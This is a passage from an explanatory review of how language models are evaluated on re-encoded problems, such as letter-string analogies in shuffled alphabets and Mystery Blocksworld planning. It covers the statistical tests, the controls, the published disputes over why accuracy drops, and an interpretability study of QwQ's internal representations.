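Chance alone produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, and a z beyond 4.2 very rarely. The test measures the strength of the evidence but not the size of the drop, which has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 14 to 36 points.

When few problems change outcome between encodings, the choice of test matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions and found the exact one too conservative. They favour the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For nine losses and two gains, the exact test gives a probability of 6.5% and the mid-p test 3.9%, so only the mid-p result is below the usual 5% threshold.

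Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, applied McNemar's test to altered versions of well-known puzzles. One puzzle asks for the fewest races needed to find the fastest three of 25 horses, and changing the horses to bunnies doesn't change the solution. When the animals changed, GPT-4 and Claude went from right to wrong on significantly more problems than they went from wrong to right. The researchers' starting hypothesis is that a genuine reasoner would switch equally often in each direction. They conclude that most of the models they tested still struggle with logical reasoning, but the test alone shows only that the change of wording affected accuracy. That could also happen to a solver that reasons well but reads unfamiliar wording less reliably.

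A non-significant result also doesn't prove that a model is equivariant. If 100 problems produced 30 losses and 30 gains, Δ would be zero and the test would find no difference, even though the outcome had changed for 60 problems. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that changes in the two directions can each be large and nearly cancel out. To support a claim of no drop, the tester should decide beforehand what difference would be negligible, say five points, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance. It also tests its method on two samples from the same model, where there is no difference to find, and on cases with a known difference.

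### Controls

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary when the problem stays the same. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice with the same prompt. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but only 11 of the 18 verdicts matched, so it must have repeated only five of its nine original rejections (56%). The 62.5% in the invented example would therefore mean little unless we also knew how consistently the model judges repeated originals.

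Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between repeated runs from the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs reduces only the variation between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the tester uses single runs and ignores that both models answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question and averaging the runs reduces this to between two and four points. The same reasoning applies to two encodings of one problem. In both of its benchmarks, Ma's team instead set the models' randomness close to zero, which makes answers more repeatable. Wang considers this a brittle remedy that works only for exactly the same model.

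Testing a model under several random mappings shows how much the choice of symbols affects its accuracy. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on which new names the planning problems used, so testers should publish the spread as well as the average. They also shouldn't treat 100 problems under ten mappings as 1,000 independent problems. To estimate uncertainty, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, keeping all versions of a question together.

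A graded re-encoding replaces more symbols at each step, for example a quarter, then half, then all of them, while keeping the earlier replacements. If accuracy drops sharply at one step, the model may depend on a particular symbol replaced there. A steady decline would be consistent with each unfamiliar symbol making the problem harder. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) uses a simple version of this design, comparing French test questions with lightly and heavily edited copies. The 2025 benchmark replaces operators and numerals separately, which is less informative as a scale because the two differ in kind as well as in number.

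When a tester replaces only some of the words, the model may still succeed by using the rest. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) checks for this by comparing a consistent cipher, which always gives a word the same replacement, with a random one, which picks a new replacement every time the word occurs. Nobody can decode the random cipher, so any success on it must come from the unchanged words or from guessing. The difference in accuracy between the two ciphers measures how much the model learned from the mapping.

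Testing people on both versions can show whether the new one is harder in general. Researchers have also made this comparison with altered alphabets. If people also lose 20 points, a similar drop in a model is weak evidence of a failing specific to machines. Human scores depend on who is tested. In *A2RBench*, five doctoral students in computer science solved 68.5% of 108 tasks, five computer science undergraduates 48.3%, and five other undergraduates 25.2%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.8%. The often-quoted gap between "humans" and the best model uses only the doctoral students' score. All three groups worked on 36 puzzles in both original and re-encoded form, but the published tables combine the two forms, so they don't provide a human Δ to compare with the models'.

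Finally, testers should count unusable responses separately from wrong answers. A model that responds 0110 when the correct answer is JQQJ has solved the problem but failed to write the answer in the new symbols. Some models don't produce a readable answer. *A2RBench* classified every response from Qwen3-8B as a collapse, a category for failures of format or of the whole reasoning process, so the model's score of zero may have little to do with abstraction. Format errors can also distort retention. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* notes that Llama Nemotron often found the right plan for ordinary problems but wrote it in a form that the grading program couldn't read. This lowered its original accuracy and may have inflated its retention, which was the highest in the comparison at 40%.

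Length limits can instead enlarge Δ, because a model may need more tokens for re-encoded problems. QwQ-32B averaged 3,633 tokens on ordinary planning problems and 16,186 on renamed ones. Ma and colleagues generally stopped responses after 2,096 tokens, so their models may have been cut off more often on re-encoded problems. A tester can detect this by reporting the share of correct, wrong, unreadable and cut-off responses for each encoding. Discarding unreadable and cut-off responses would introduce a new bias, because a model may produce more of them on harder problems.

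## Letter-string analogies with altered alphabets

In December 2022, three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that a language model could solve letter-string puzzles at least as well as their students. Two other teams then posed the puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets. The models did much worse, while people's accuracy hardly changed on the simplest puzzles. Researchers have since disagreed about why the models' accuracy fell.

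### GPT-3 in the ordinary alphabet

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave four kinds of analogy problem to GPT-3, an OpenAI model of that year. They posed them zero-shot, meaning without any training or practice on the task. Their letter strings came in six types. The table shows each type in the ordinary alphabet and its exact re-encoding in a shuffled alphabet that critics later used, xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse:

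| Task | Ordinary | Shuffled | What the solver needs from the alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde | xylk → xylkw | The letter after the last one |
| Successor | abcd → abce | xylk → xylw | The letter after the last one |
| Predecessor | bcde → acde | ylkw → xlkw | The letter before the first one |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde → abcde | xyylkw → xylkw | Nothing |
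| Fix the sequence | abcwe → abcde | xyliw → xylkw | The letter missing from the sequence |
| Sort | adcbe → abcde | xklyw → xylkw | The order of the given letters |

In each puzzle, the solver sees how one string changes and must change another string in the same way. In the shuffled alphabet, if xylk becomes xylw, tnjr should become tnjq.

GPT-3's odds of giving the expected answer were 1.76 times those of 57 undergraduates. Its lead came mainly from the simplest puzzles, in which the second string differs from the first only in its letters. Harder puzzles also double the letters, reverse them or turn them into numbers, so the solver has to adapt the rule. GPT-3 and the students both did worse on puzzles with more of these complications, which the researchers call generalizations. The types of puzzle that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of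 0.7.

GPT-3 also did well when words replaced letters. For example, if abc becomes abd, "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". Webb and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-3 had an abstract notion of "next" that applied to temperatures as well as letters. Other researchers have since examined this possibility by looking inside models. On a new set of number grids, GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 40 students. Webb and colleagues concluded that large language models had developed an ability to reason by analogy without being specifically trained for it.

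### Shuffled letters and unfamiliar symbols

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles before, since many web pages discuss letter strings. Webb's team had acknowledged this possibility to the journal's reviewers. Hodel and West therefore changed the puzzles by writing the shuffled alphabet above into the prompt and increasing the step from one letter to two, so that xylk became xylb instead of xylw.

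With both changes, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles in four of the six tasks. It stayed close to its original accuracy only when removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters. Hodel and West point out that neither task requires producing a letter that isn't already in the string. At the University of Washington, 121 students did about as well on the new puzzles as on the originals, although Webb had predicted that people would struggle with them too.

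A larger step changes the rule, however, so it isn't a re-encoding. GPT-3's accuracy also fell on most tasks when the step was two in the ordinary alphabet, so the new symbols can't account for the whole loss. Hodel and West also tested the shuffled alphabet with a step of one, to check that GPT-3 could handle the new format. Accuracy was lower than in the original puzzles but mostly above 20%, although their text and chart caption disagree about which tasks were exceptions. Accuracy also fell when they included the ordinary alphabet in the prompt but called it "fictional".

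In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) kept the step at one and varied the alphabet. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, making seven alphabets at each level. Each level had 420 puzzles, as did the ordinary alphabet. They also made two alphabets of ten non-letter symbols, with 40 successor and predecessor puzzles. The prompt always listed the alphabet, even the ordinary one, so every version contained the same kind of information.

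They tested 136 people online and three OpenAI models. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75.3% of the puzzles, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. These averages include the ordinary alphabet, so they don't measure how much accuracy fell on the altered ones. People's accuracy stayed roughly level as more letters changed position in the alphabet. The models' accuracy fell when the alphabet changed and fell sharply again when symbols replaced the letters.

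Moving only a few letters of the alphabet can leave a puzzle's answer unchanged. In Lewis and Mitchell's sample prompt, u and b have swapped places. The example changes aucd to auce, and the model must apply the same change to ijkl. The answer is ijkm, as it would be in the ordinary alphabet. A model that ignored the new order would get this puzzle right, so accuracy on alphabets with few letters moved may overstate how well the models were using the alphabet in the prompt.

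Lewis and Mitchell also used a comprehension check like the one in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They asked the models which letter came next or before in the new alphabet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for pairs in which at least one letter had moved, and for pairs of symbols:

| | 2 moved | 5 moved | 10 moved | 20 moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter, GPT-3 | 82 | 76 | 85 | 84 | 100 |
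| Next letter, GPT-3.5 | 89 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| Next letter, GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Previous letter, GPT-3.5 | 49 | 72 | 92 | 87 | 94 |
| Previous letter, GPT-4 | 93 | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

GPT-4 could evidently find neighbouring letters in the new alphabets. GPT-3.5 had the most trouble finding the previous letter when only two letters had moved. The figure of 49% is rough, since there were just 28 questions at that level, but if unfamiliarity alone caused the errors, one would expect more trouble when more letters had moved. An alphabet with two letters out of place looks much like the ordinary one, which may have led GPT-3.5 to answer from memory.

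Models can struggle to work backwards even in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that, given two examples, two small models largely solved successor puzzles, but one of them, Gemma, got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time on predecessor puzzles.

The wrong answers give more direct evidence of reliance on familiar patterns. Lewis and Mitchell examined 184 errors by people and about 160 each by GPT-3 and GPT-4. Some of the models' errors came from using the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, a mistake very few people made. Other answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. If fghi becomes fghj, someone might reasonably replace the last letter of efgh with j. Such answers made up 39% of people's errors, 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The puzzles have no single correct answer, so accuracy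 here means agreement with the answer Webb's team expected.

### Harder strings, number grids and stories

In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested whether the same weakness appeared in harder puzzles and in two of the other kinds of analogy. They first added Webb's generalizations to the puzzles in altered alphabets. People's average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% with one generalization and to 26% with three, while GPT-4's fell from 45% to 27% and then to 20%. People also did much worse with symbols than with letters once a puzzle contained a generalization, so their performance was steady across alphabets only on the simplest puzzles.

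The number grids have three rows and three columns, with one cell missing. For example, the rows might be 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 followed by a blank. The researchers either replaced the digits with symbols or moved the blank to a random position. They tested 301 people and two models, with these average accuracies in per cent:

| | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
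| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |

Replacing the digits with other symbols made little difference. The averages aren't perfectly comparable, because the symbol version leaves out puzzles in which the digits rise or fall in sequence. Even so, unfamiliar symbols alone clearly did not stop GPT-4 from finding the pattern. The solver doesn't need to consult an alphabet for these grids, because it only matters which symbols are the same.

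Moving the blank lowered both models' scores by about 33 points. The solver then has to supply a different cell from different information, so this isn't strictly a re-encoding. The change could matter especially to a language model, because the answer is the next piece of text only when the blank is in the last cell. Otherwise, the model has to use cells on both sides of the blank. GPT-4 correctly stated where the blank was in all nine trials, so it hadn't misread the grid, but GPT-3.5 did so in only six.

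The story analogies came from a psychology study that predates language models. In one, a mule sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. The solver has to choose which of two other stories has the same causal structure. In the correct one, a girl suspects some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the incorrect one, the girl wants the records, can't afford them and then decides they are probably boring.

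Swapping the order of the two options is an exact re-encoding, since it only exchanges the labels A and B. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 18 such problems in both orders. It answered all 18 correctly when the right story came first, but only 13 when it came second. The accuracy of 240 people was 78% in both orders. All five of GPT-4's changed answers went from right to wrong when the right story was moved to second place, which gives a p-value of 0.063 on McNemar's exact test and 0.031 on the mid-p version. This is borderline for a single experiment, but Webb's data had already shown the same bias, with 16 correct answers in one order and 11 in the other.

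Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story often resembled the original story sentence by sentence, which could give the answer away. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, it isn't clear that rewriting hurt GPT-4's accuracy more than people's. The journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), replaced "Large Language Models" in the title with the narrower "GPT Models", which fits the evidence better.

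### The counting objection

A solver can recall from memory that m follows l in the ordinary alphabet, but has to look up the order of a shuffled one. To find what follows r in the shuffled alphabet, the solver has to locate r in the prompt and read the next letter, or the one after that for a step of two.

Webb and colleagues replied in a 2024 preprint that appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in May 2025. They attribute the models' failures to the counting needed to convert letters into positions, not to a lack of analogical reasoning.

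GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles on its own. When the researchers let it write and run programs, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the 196 people who attempted the same set. The version with this tool scored 22.5% when told not to run code, so the improvement came from the code and not from some other feature of that version. Reasoning step by step in words also helped, but less than code did.

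They also considered whether GPT-4 had seen the answers. An older version, whose training data ended before Hodel and West published their puzzles, did about as badly without code. With code, GPT-4 did almost as well on a new shuffled alphabet that the team made. Memorized answers are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

A transcript in the preprint shows what the code contributed. In the example, qahv becomes qahm, and the question is about kwbf. GPT-4 wrote a program that converted the letters of the example into positions, counting from 0:

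12, 13, 14, 15 → 12, 13, 14, 17

GPT-4 then stated in words that the last position had risen by two. Another program added two to the position of f and returned the letter at the new position, t, which gave the correct answer, kwbt. According to the journal article, GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions, but in this example the code also applied the rule.

GPT-4 worked out the rule itself, but after translating the puzzle into numbers, a familiar encoding. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it makes the solution more human-like, because people also solve unfamiliar problems by relating them to familiar ones. They add that GPT-4 translated the puzzle without being told to. The result is good evidence against the idea that GPT-4 could only retrieve puzzles it had seen, but weaker evidence that it could reason directly about the order of the shuffled letters.

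The preprint also lists the errors that GPT-4 made with code on ten puzzles of each type at each step size. Subtracting them gives the number it solved:

| Task | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 |
| Predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 60 | 40 | 30 |

If counting is the obstacle, a step of two should be harder than a step of one, and code should remove most of the difference. Without code, GPT-4 did worse at a step of two, but so did people, and GPT-3 had trouble with the larger step even in the ordinary alphabet, whose order it had learned. With code, the difference between 40 and 30 was not statistically significant, though a test with 120 puzzles could easily miss a real difference of that size.

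Nearly all of that difference comes from extending the sequence. In the nine puzzles it failed, GPT-4 didn't use code to measure the step in the example and assumed the step was one. Webb and colleagues see this as further evidence that counting limits the model. A critic could answer that GPT-4 had the means to count but failed to notice that it needed to. Noticing that xylk became xylkb instead of xylkw is part of finding the rule.

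GPT-4's failures at fixing a sequence are harder to explain by counting, since it failed all 20 of these puzzles even with code. In 16 of them, its answer fitted another valid rule. Sorting puzzles are ambiguous in the same way. When xklyw becomes xylkw, the solver may think the rule is to swap the second and fourth letters, and so turn hrqaj into haqrj instead of the expected jrqah. The difficulty in these tasks seems to be choosing the intended rule.

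Puzzles with a step of one are a better test of whether counting is necessary. Lewis and Mitchell reply that a solver only needs to understand "next" and "previous" and apply them to the alphabet in the prompt, without knowing that b is its sixth letter. Their comprehension check supports this, because GPT-4 almost always named the neighbouring letter correctly but still lost accuracy on the puzzles.

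However, the check only tests whether a model can name the letter after k. To solve a puzzle, the model has to see k change to w and recognize that w is the next letter. GPT-4 was poor at stating such relations. When Webb and colleagues asked it for the distance between two letters at most two places apart, it was right only 10.8% of the time. Picking at random from the possible distances would do better, so GPT-4 may have misunderstood the question as well as miscounted.

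Webb's team treats working out how far apart two letters are as a preliminary step that provides the material for the analogy, but Lewis and Mitchell think the altered puzzles are meant to test the ability to grasp how letters are related in a new alphabet. Mitchell and Hofstadter had earlier built a computer model of letter-string analogies and specified that the puzzles should not depend on arithmetic. Printing each letter's position in the prompt would separate the two explanations better than code does, since the model would still have to find and apply the rule itself. Lewis and Mitchell also note that Webb's team did not try code on alphabets of symbols.

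The claim of roughly human accuracy depends on which people are used for comparison. At a step of two, participants in the reply solved only 51.5% of the puzzles, while Hodel and West's students did about as well with the same alphabet and step as on the original puzzles. The students had seen an introductory example in the shuffled alphabet, and each also solved puzzles in the ordinary one. Webb's participants were paid volunteers from an online platform, and their example didn't use the shuffled alphabet. These differences in preparation may explain much of the gap, and they make matching human accuracy less impressive than it sounds.

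### Children and adults

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave children, adults and models short puzzles such as "ab becomes ac, so what does jk become?" The puzzles used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet (near transfer) or a list of symbols (far transfer). Children and adults easily applied what they knew to the unfamiliar sequences. The models did not, although they have had more practice with alphabets than either group.

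This result makes it hard to argue that the altered puzzles demand advanced skills, since a puzzle that a child can solve can't require much arithmetic. But the puzzles may still be hard for a model for reasons unrelated to analogy. Children can look along a printed list and point to the next item, whereas a model has to find it among the tokens of the prompt.

The Greek alphabet is a useful intermediate case because its order appears in a lot of text, so a model should be able to recall it. Errors there would be harder to attribute to trouble looking up an unfamiliar order. Errors with the list of symbols could come from either that trouble or weak abstract reasoning. The study first appeared in 2024, so its models date from the same period as those tested earlier in this dispute.

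### Reasoning models in 2026

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now of historical interest, and the strongest recent model does very well on the same test. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models all 1,200 of the puzzles from Webb's reply, 600 at each step size. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, with each model's weakest task at a step of two:

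| Model | Step of one | Step of two | Weakest task at a step of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 | Extend the sequence, 93 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 | Fix the sequence, 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 | Sort, 30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 | Fix the sequence, 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 | Fix the sequence, 7 |

GPT-5.4 missed only 5 puzzles at a step of one and 16 at a step of two. Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people scored at a step of two in Webb's study. Long and colleagues don't describe giving the models a code tool, so written reasoning was apparently enough to keep track of the new order. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the puzzles with a step of one, about ten points fewer than at high effort. This fits the idea that extra work accounted for part of the earlier models' difficulty, though more reasoning may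 also help a model find the rule.

Counting doesn't explain the differences between the weaker models very well. GLM-5.3's accuracy halved at the larger step, as counting would predict, but Qwen3.8-27B lost less than two points, which could be chance. Qwen mainly had trouble with fixing a sequence, where it solved 3% of the puzzles at a step of two, compared with an average of about 75% on the other five tasks. Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer, so some of these errors may follow a valid alternative rule, as most of GPT-4's did.

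The study doesn't test the models on the ordinary alphabet, so we can't calculate the accuracy drop or retention. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4, which solves 99% of the re-encoded puzzles and so can have lost at most one percentage point. For GLM-5.3, we can't tell whether the shuffled alphabet caused the errors or the model would have made them anyway.

All the puzzles also use the shuffled alphabet that Hodel and West published in 2023, and anyone can download the puzzles. Webb's team had tested GPT-4 with a second alphabet to rule out memorization, but Long and colleagues didn't repeat that check. GPT-5.4's training data may therefore have included this "unfamiliar" order.

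## Planning problems with renamed actions

A plan either works or it doesn't, and a program can check it, whereas some letter-string puzzles have more than one defensible answer. Renaming the actions does not change which plans work, so planning problems are well suited to testing whether a model follows the stated rules or relies on what the names usually mean.

### Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld

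Blocksworld is a toy world with a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack it from the block below. It can take only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top. Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules but gives the actions and facts unrelated names:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
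|---|---|---|
| Actions | pick up | attack |
| | put down | succumb |
| | stack | overcome |
| | unstack | feast |
| Facts | on the table | planet |
| | clear | province |
| | hand empty | harmony |
| | holding | pain |
| | on top of | craves |

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, give a short problem in both forms. Block b is on block c, and the goal is to put c on b. Their plain version identifies the blocks by colour, but letters make the match easier to see:

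| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | b is on c; a, c and d are on the table; a, b and d are clear; the hand is empty | b craves c; planet a, c and d; province a, b and d; harmony |
| Goal | c is on b | c craves b |
| Step 1 | unstack b from c | feast b from c |
| Step 2 | put down b | succumb b |
| Step 3 | pick up c | attack c |
| Step 4 | stack c on b | overcome c from b |

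A solver can find the second plan without thinking of blocks. Under the rules in the prompt, the solver can attack an object only if there is harmony and the object is both province and planet. At the start, c is not province, so the solver cannot attack it. Feasting b from c makes c province but ends the harmony. Succumbing b restores harmony, and the solver can then attack c and overcome it from b to reach the goal.

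Valmeekam and colleagues trace the idea of disguising planning problems to Drew McDermott, who introduced such problems at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that planning programs worked from the rules alone. PlanBench adapted the idea for language models. The benchmark has about 26,250 prompts, including 600 Blocksworld problems and 285 about delivering packages by truck and plane. Its disguised versions use either misleading words, as above, or random strings. Besides making plans, models have to check them, predict the results of actions and replan after an unexpected event.

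### GPT-4's early results

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 planning problems when the prompt included one solved example. It solved only 26 when the problems used misleading names and 12 when they used random ones. InstructGPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 14 with misleading names. PlanBench's table lists this as 0.23%, but the correct figure is 2.3%.

In a companion study, Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the prompt. These are the numbers of problems that GPT-4 solved out of 600:

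| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, example with reasoning | 214 | 54 | not tested |
| PDDL, one example | 75 | 17 | not tested |
| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | not tested |

The two English versions differ in more than their names. The ordinary prompt explains the rules in natural sentences, such as "I can only pick up or unstack one block at a time." The disguised prompt lists the facts that each action requires, makes true and makes false. This difference could account for some of the drop, but in PDDL, the formal planning language, only the names change. GPT-4's score in PDDL still fell from 106 to 3 when the prompt included no example, so the names must have mattered a great deal.

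Feedback on its mistakes helped GPT-4 much less with the disguised problems than with the ordinary ones. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 problems of each kind that GPT-4 had failed and gave it error reports from the plan checker VAL for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the ordinary problems but only 5 of the disguised ones.

GPT-4's plans for the disguised problems were not close to correct either. The researchers gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planning program that can repair a faulty plan. For ordinary problems, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from nothing. For disguised problems, starting from GPT-4's plan saved no steps, and LPG needed an average of 16.1.

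Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning should survive a change of names. The results fit contextually evoked abstraction, but they don't show how much of the drop came from the extra effort of working with misleading words. The researchers tested people only on ordinary Blocksworld, where 39 of 50 participants produced a valid plan, so there is no human accuracy drop to compare with GPT-4's. Effort may have mattered, because in the row with reasoning, an example that tracked the state after each action more than doubled GPT-4's score with misleading names, although only to 9%.

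### Newer models and twenty vocabularies

Reasoning models offered a way to test whether more working would help. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (February 2026) compared eight models on 300 problems with four blocks, using the ordinary names and then "attack", "feast" and the rest. The last four models in the table are reasoning models:

| Model | Ordinary (%) | Renamed (%) | Retention (%) | Average tokens, ordinary | Average tokens, renamed |
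|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 18 | 20 | 556 | 3,837 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 1,390 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38 | 0 | 0 | 353 | 1,479 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 40 | 2 | 5 | 760 | 1,142 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81 | 8 | 10 | 2,387 | 8,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66 | 10 | 15 | 2,674 | 10,636 |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 48 | 19 | 40 | 1,162 | 9,200 |
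| QwQ-32B | 96 | 35 | 36 | 3,633 | 16,186 |

Every model wrote more when the names changed, but this did not guarantee success. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved more of the renamed problems than either of the DeepSeek models and almost as many as Nemotron. These results, from the researchers' own table, contradict their claim that reasoning models consistently outperform ordinary ones. QwQ did stand out, and some of its failures may be unfinished responses, because its successful solutions usually took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens and the researchers cut its responses off at 24,576.

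The choice of new names made a large difference. The researchers tested QwQ on the original disguise and 14 new ones, then added five more to test an explanation of the results. Half of the 20 vocabularies appear below:

| Names for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Theme | QwQ's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | Random strings | 65 |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | Dark mysticism | 48 |
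| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | Spirituality | 47 |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | The original disguise | 33 |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | Invented words | 29 |
| chop, serve, season, taste | Cooking | 27 |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | Law | 14 |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | Handling objects | 7 |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | Gardening | 5 |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | Reversible actions | 5 |

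The researchers give the range as 5% to 47%, apparently leaving out the random strings and overlooking the 48% result. They also report QwQ's accuracy with the original disguise as both 33% and 35%. These discrepancies are small compared with the differences between vocabularies.

Their explanation is that related words suggest a coherent but wrong world, which makes it hard for the model to set the words' usual meanings aside. The results for gardening and law fit this explanation well, as do those for the later set of reversible actions. The cooking result does not fit, because the cooking words are just as coherent, but QwQ's accuracy with them was 27%, slightly above the average of 25% for the first 15 vocabularies excluding the random strings. QwQ also did worse with invented words than with several sets of real words, even though invented words have no usual meaning to set aside.

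Some names may also lower accuracy by suggesting the wrong action. In the set about handling objects, "release" means pick up, "grasp" means put down, "separate" means stack and "combine" means unstack. In the gardening set, "plant" means pick up and "harvest" means put down. Misleading names can't be the full explanation either, since QwQ solved only 5% of the problems in the set that calls stacking "connect", which is a rather helpful name. Coherent but misleading vocabularies can clearly lower accuracy a great deal, but 20 vocabularies are too few to establish which of their properties is responsible.

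With the random strings, QwQ explicitly recognized the problem as Blocksworld and translated the strings into the usual actions, using only about 2,000 tokens. The researchers infer that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in its training data. PlanBench had published versions with random strings, and accuracy was much lower with invented words that were equally meaningless, which supports the inference. However, the "attack" and "feast" version had also been public for years, and the researchers did not see QwQ recognize that one. Strings with no associations may make it easier to notice a familiar set of rules. Either way, 65% accuracy with random strings is weak evidence that QwQ could reason without a familiar encoding, because it translated the problem back into one.

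### How QwQ's representations of the actions changed

Anyone can download QwQ, so the researchers could study what happened inside it as it worked. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a representation, a long list of numbers called a vector, which the next layer uses. The researchers wanted to know whether the vector for "attack" would come to resemble the vectors for other words that meant pick up. They obtained a vector for each action as follows:

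1. They chose a point in QwQ's reasoning, such as the 7,000th token, and searched the 100 tokens before it for mentions of the action.
2. They averaged the vectors for the tokens in each mention. For "attack", these are "att" and "ack", along with the token before them. They then averaged over all the mentions in a batch of responses.
3. They subtracted the average vector of all four actions in the same vocabulary. This removes what the four words have in common, such as a gardening theme, and leaves what distinguishes one action from the others.
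4. They averaged the results for the same action across vocabularies. The quirks of "attack", "illuminate" and "plant" should then largely cancel out, leaving what these words share as names for picking up a block.

If r(a, N) is the vector for action a in vocabulary N after the second step, the last two steps are

c(a, N) = r(a, N) − the mean of r over all actions in N,

s(a) = the mean of c(a, N) over all vocabularies.

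The researchers did the same for facts such as "planet" and "craves". They left out the random strings because QwQ had recognized the problem.

The researchers compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. As QwQ reasoned, its vectors for the same action in different vocabularies became more similar. The similarity levelled off at around 7,000 tokens, about when QwQ usually stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into plans. Vectors for different actions remained less similar. In the deeper layers, the vectors clustered by action instead of by vocabulary, and the clusters became distinct at around layers 20 to 30.

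QwQ seems to have developed a representation of what each action does in the problem even when the actions had their ordinary names. At the start of a plain Blocksworld problem, its vectors had almost no similarity to those it had developed for the disguised problems, but the similarity grew as it reasoned. If QwQ had only learned to treat "attack" as another word for "pick up", we would expect the vectors to be very similar from the start.

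Convergence alone doesn't show that QwQ used these representations. The vector for a word also reflects the text around it, and as the responses filled with similar plans, corresponding words would have appeared in similar places. Stacking and unstacking are the two actions whose descriptions name a second block, and their vectors were closer to each other than to the rest, so some of the similarity may come from grammar.

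To test whether the representations mattered, the researchers injected them into earlier stages of reasoning on 100 other problems. Wherever QwQ mentioned an action or fact between its 1,500th and 2,500th tokens, they mixed the current vector h with a later one, v:

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v.

They scaled h′ to the length of h, and QwQ then continued from there. The vector v came from successful solutions, either in the same vocabulary or averaged across vocabularies. The table shows the average change in accuracy over 14 vocabularies, in percentage points:

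| Layer | Same vocabulary | Average across vocabularies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| 30 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
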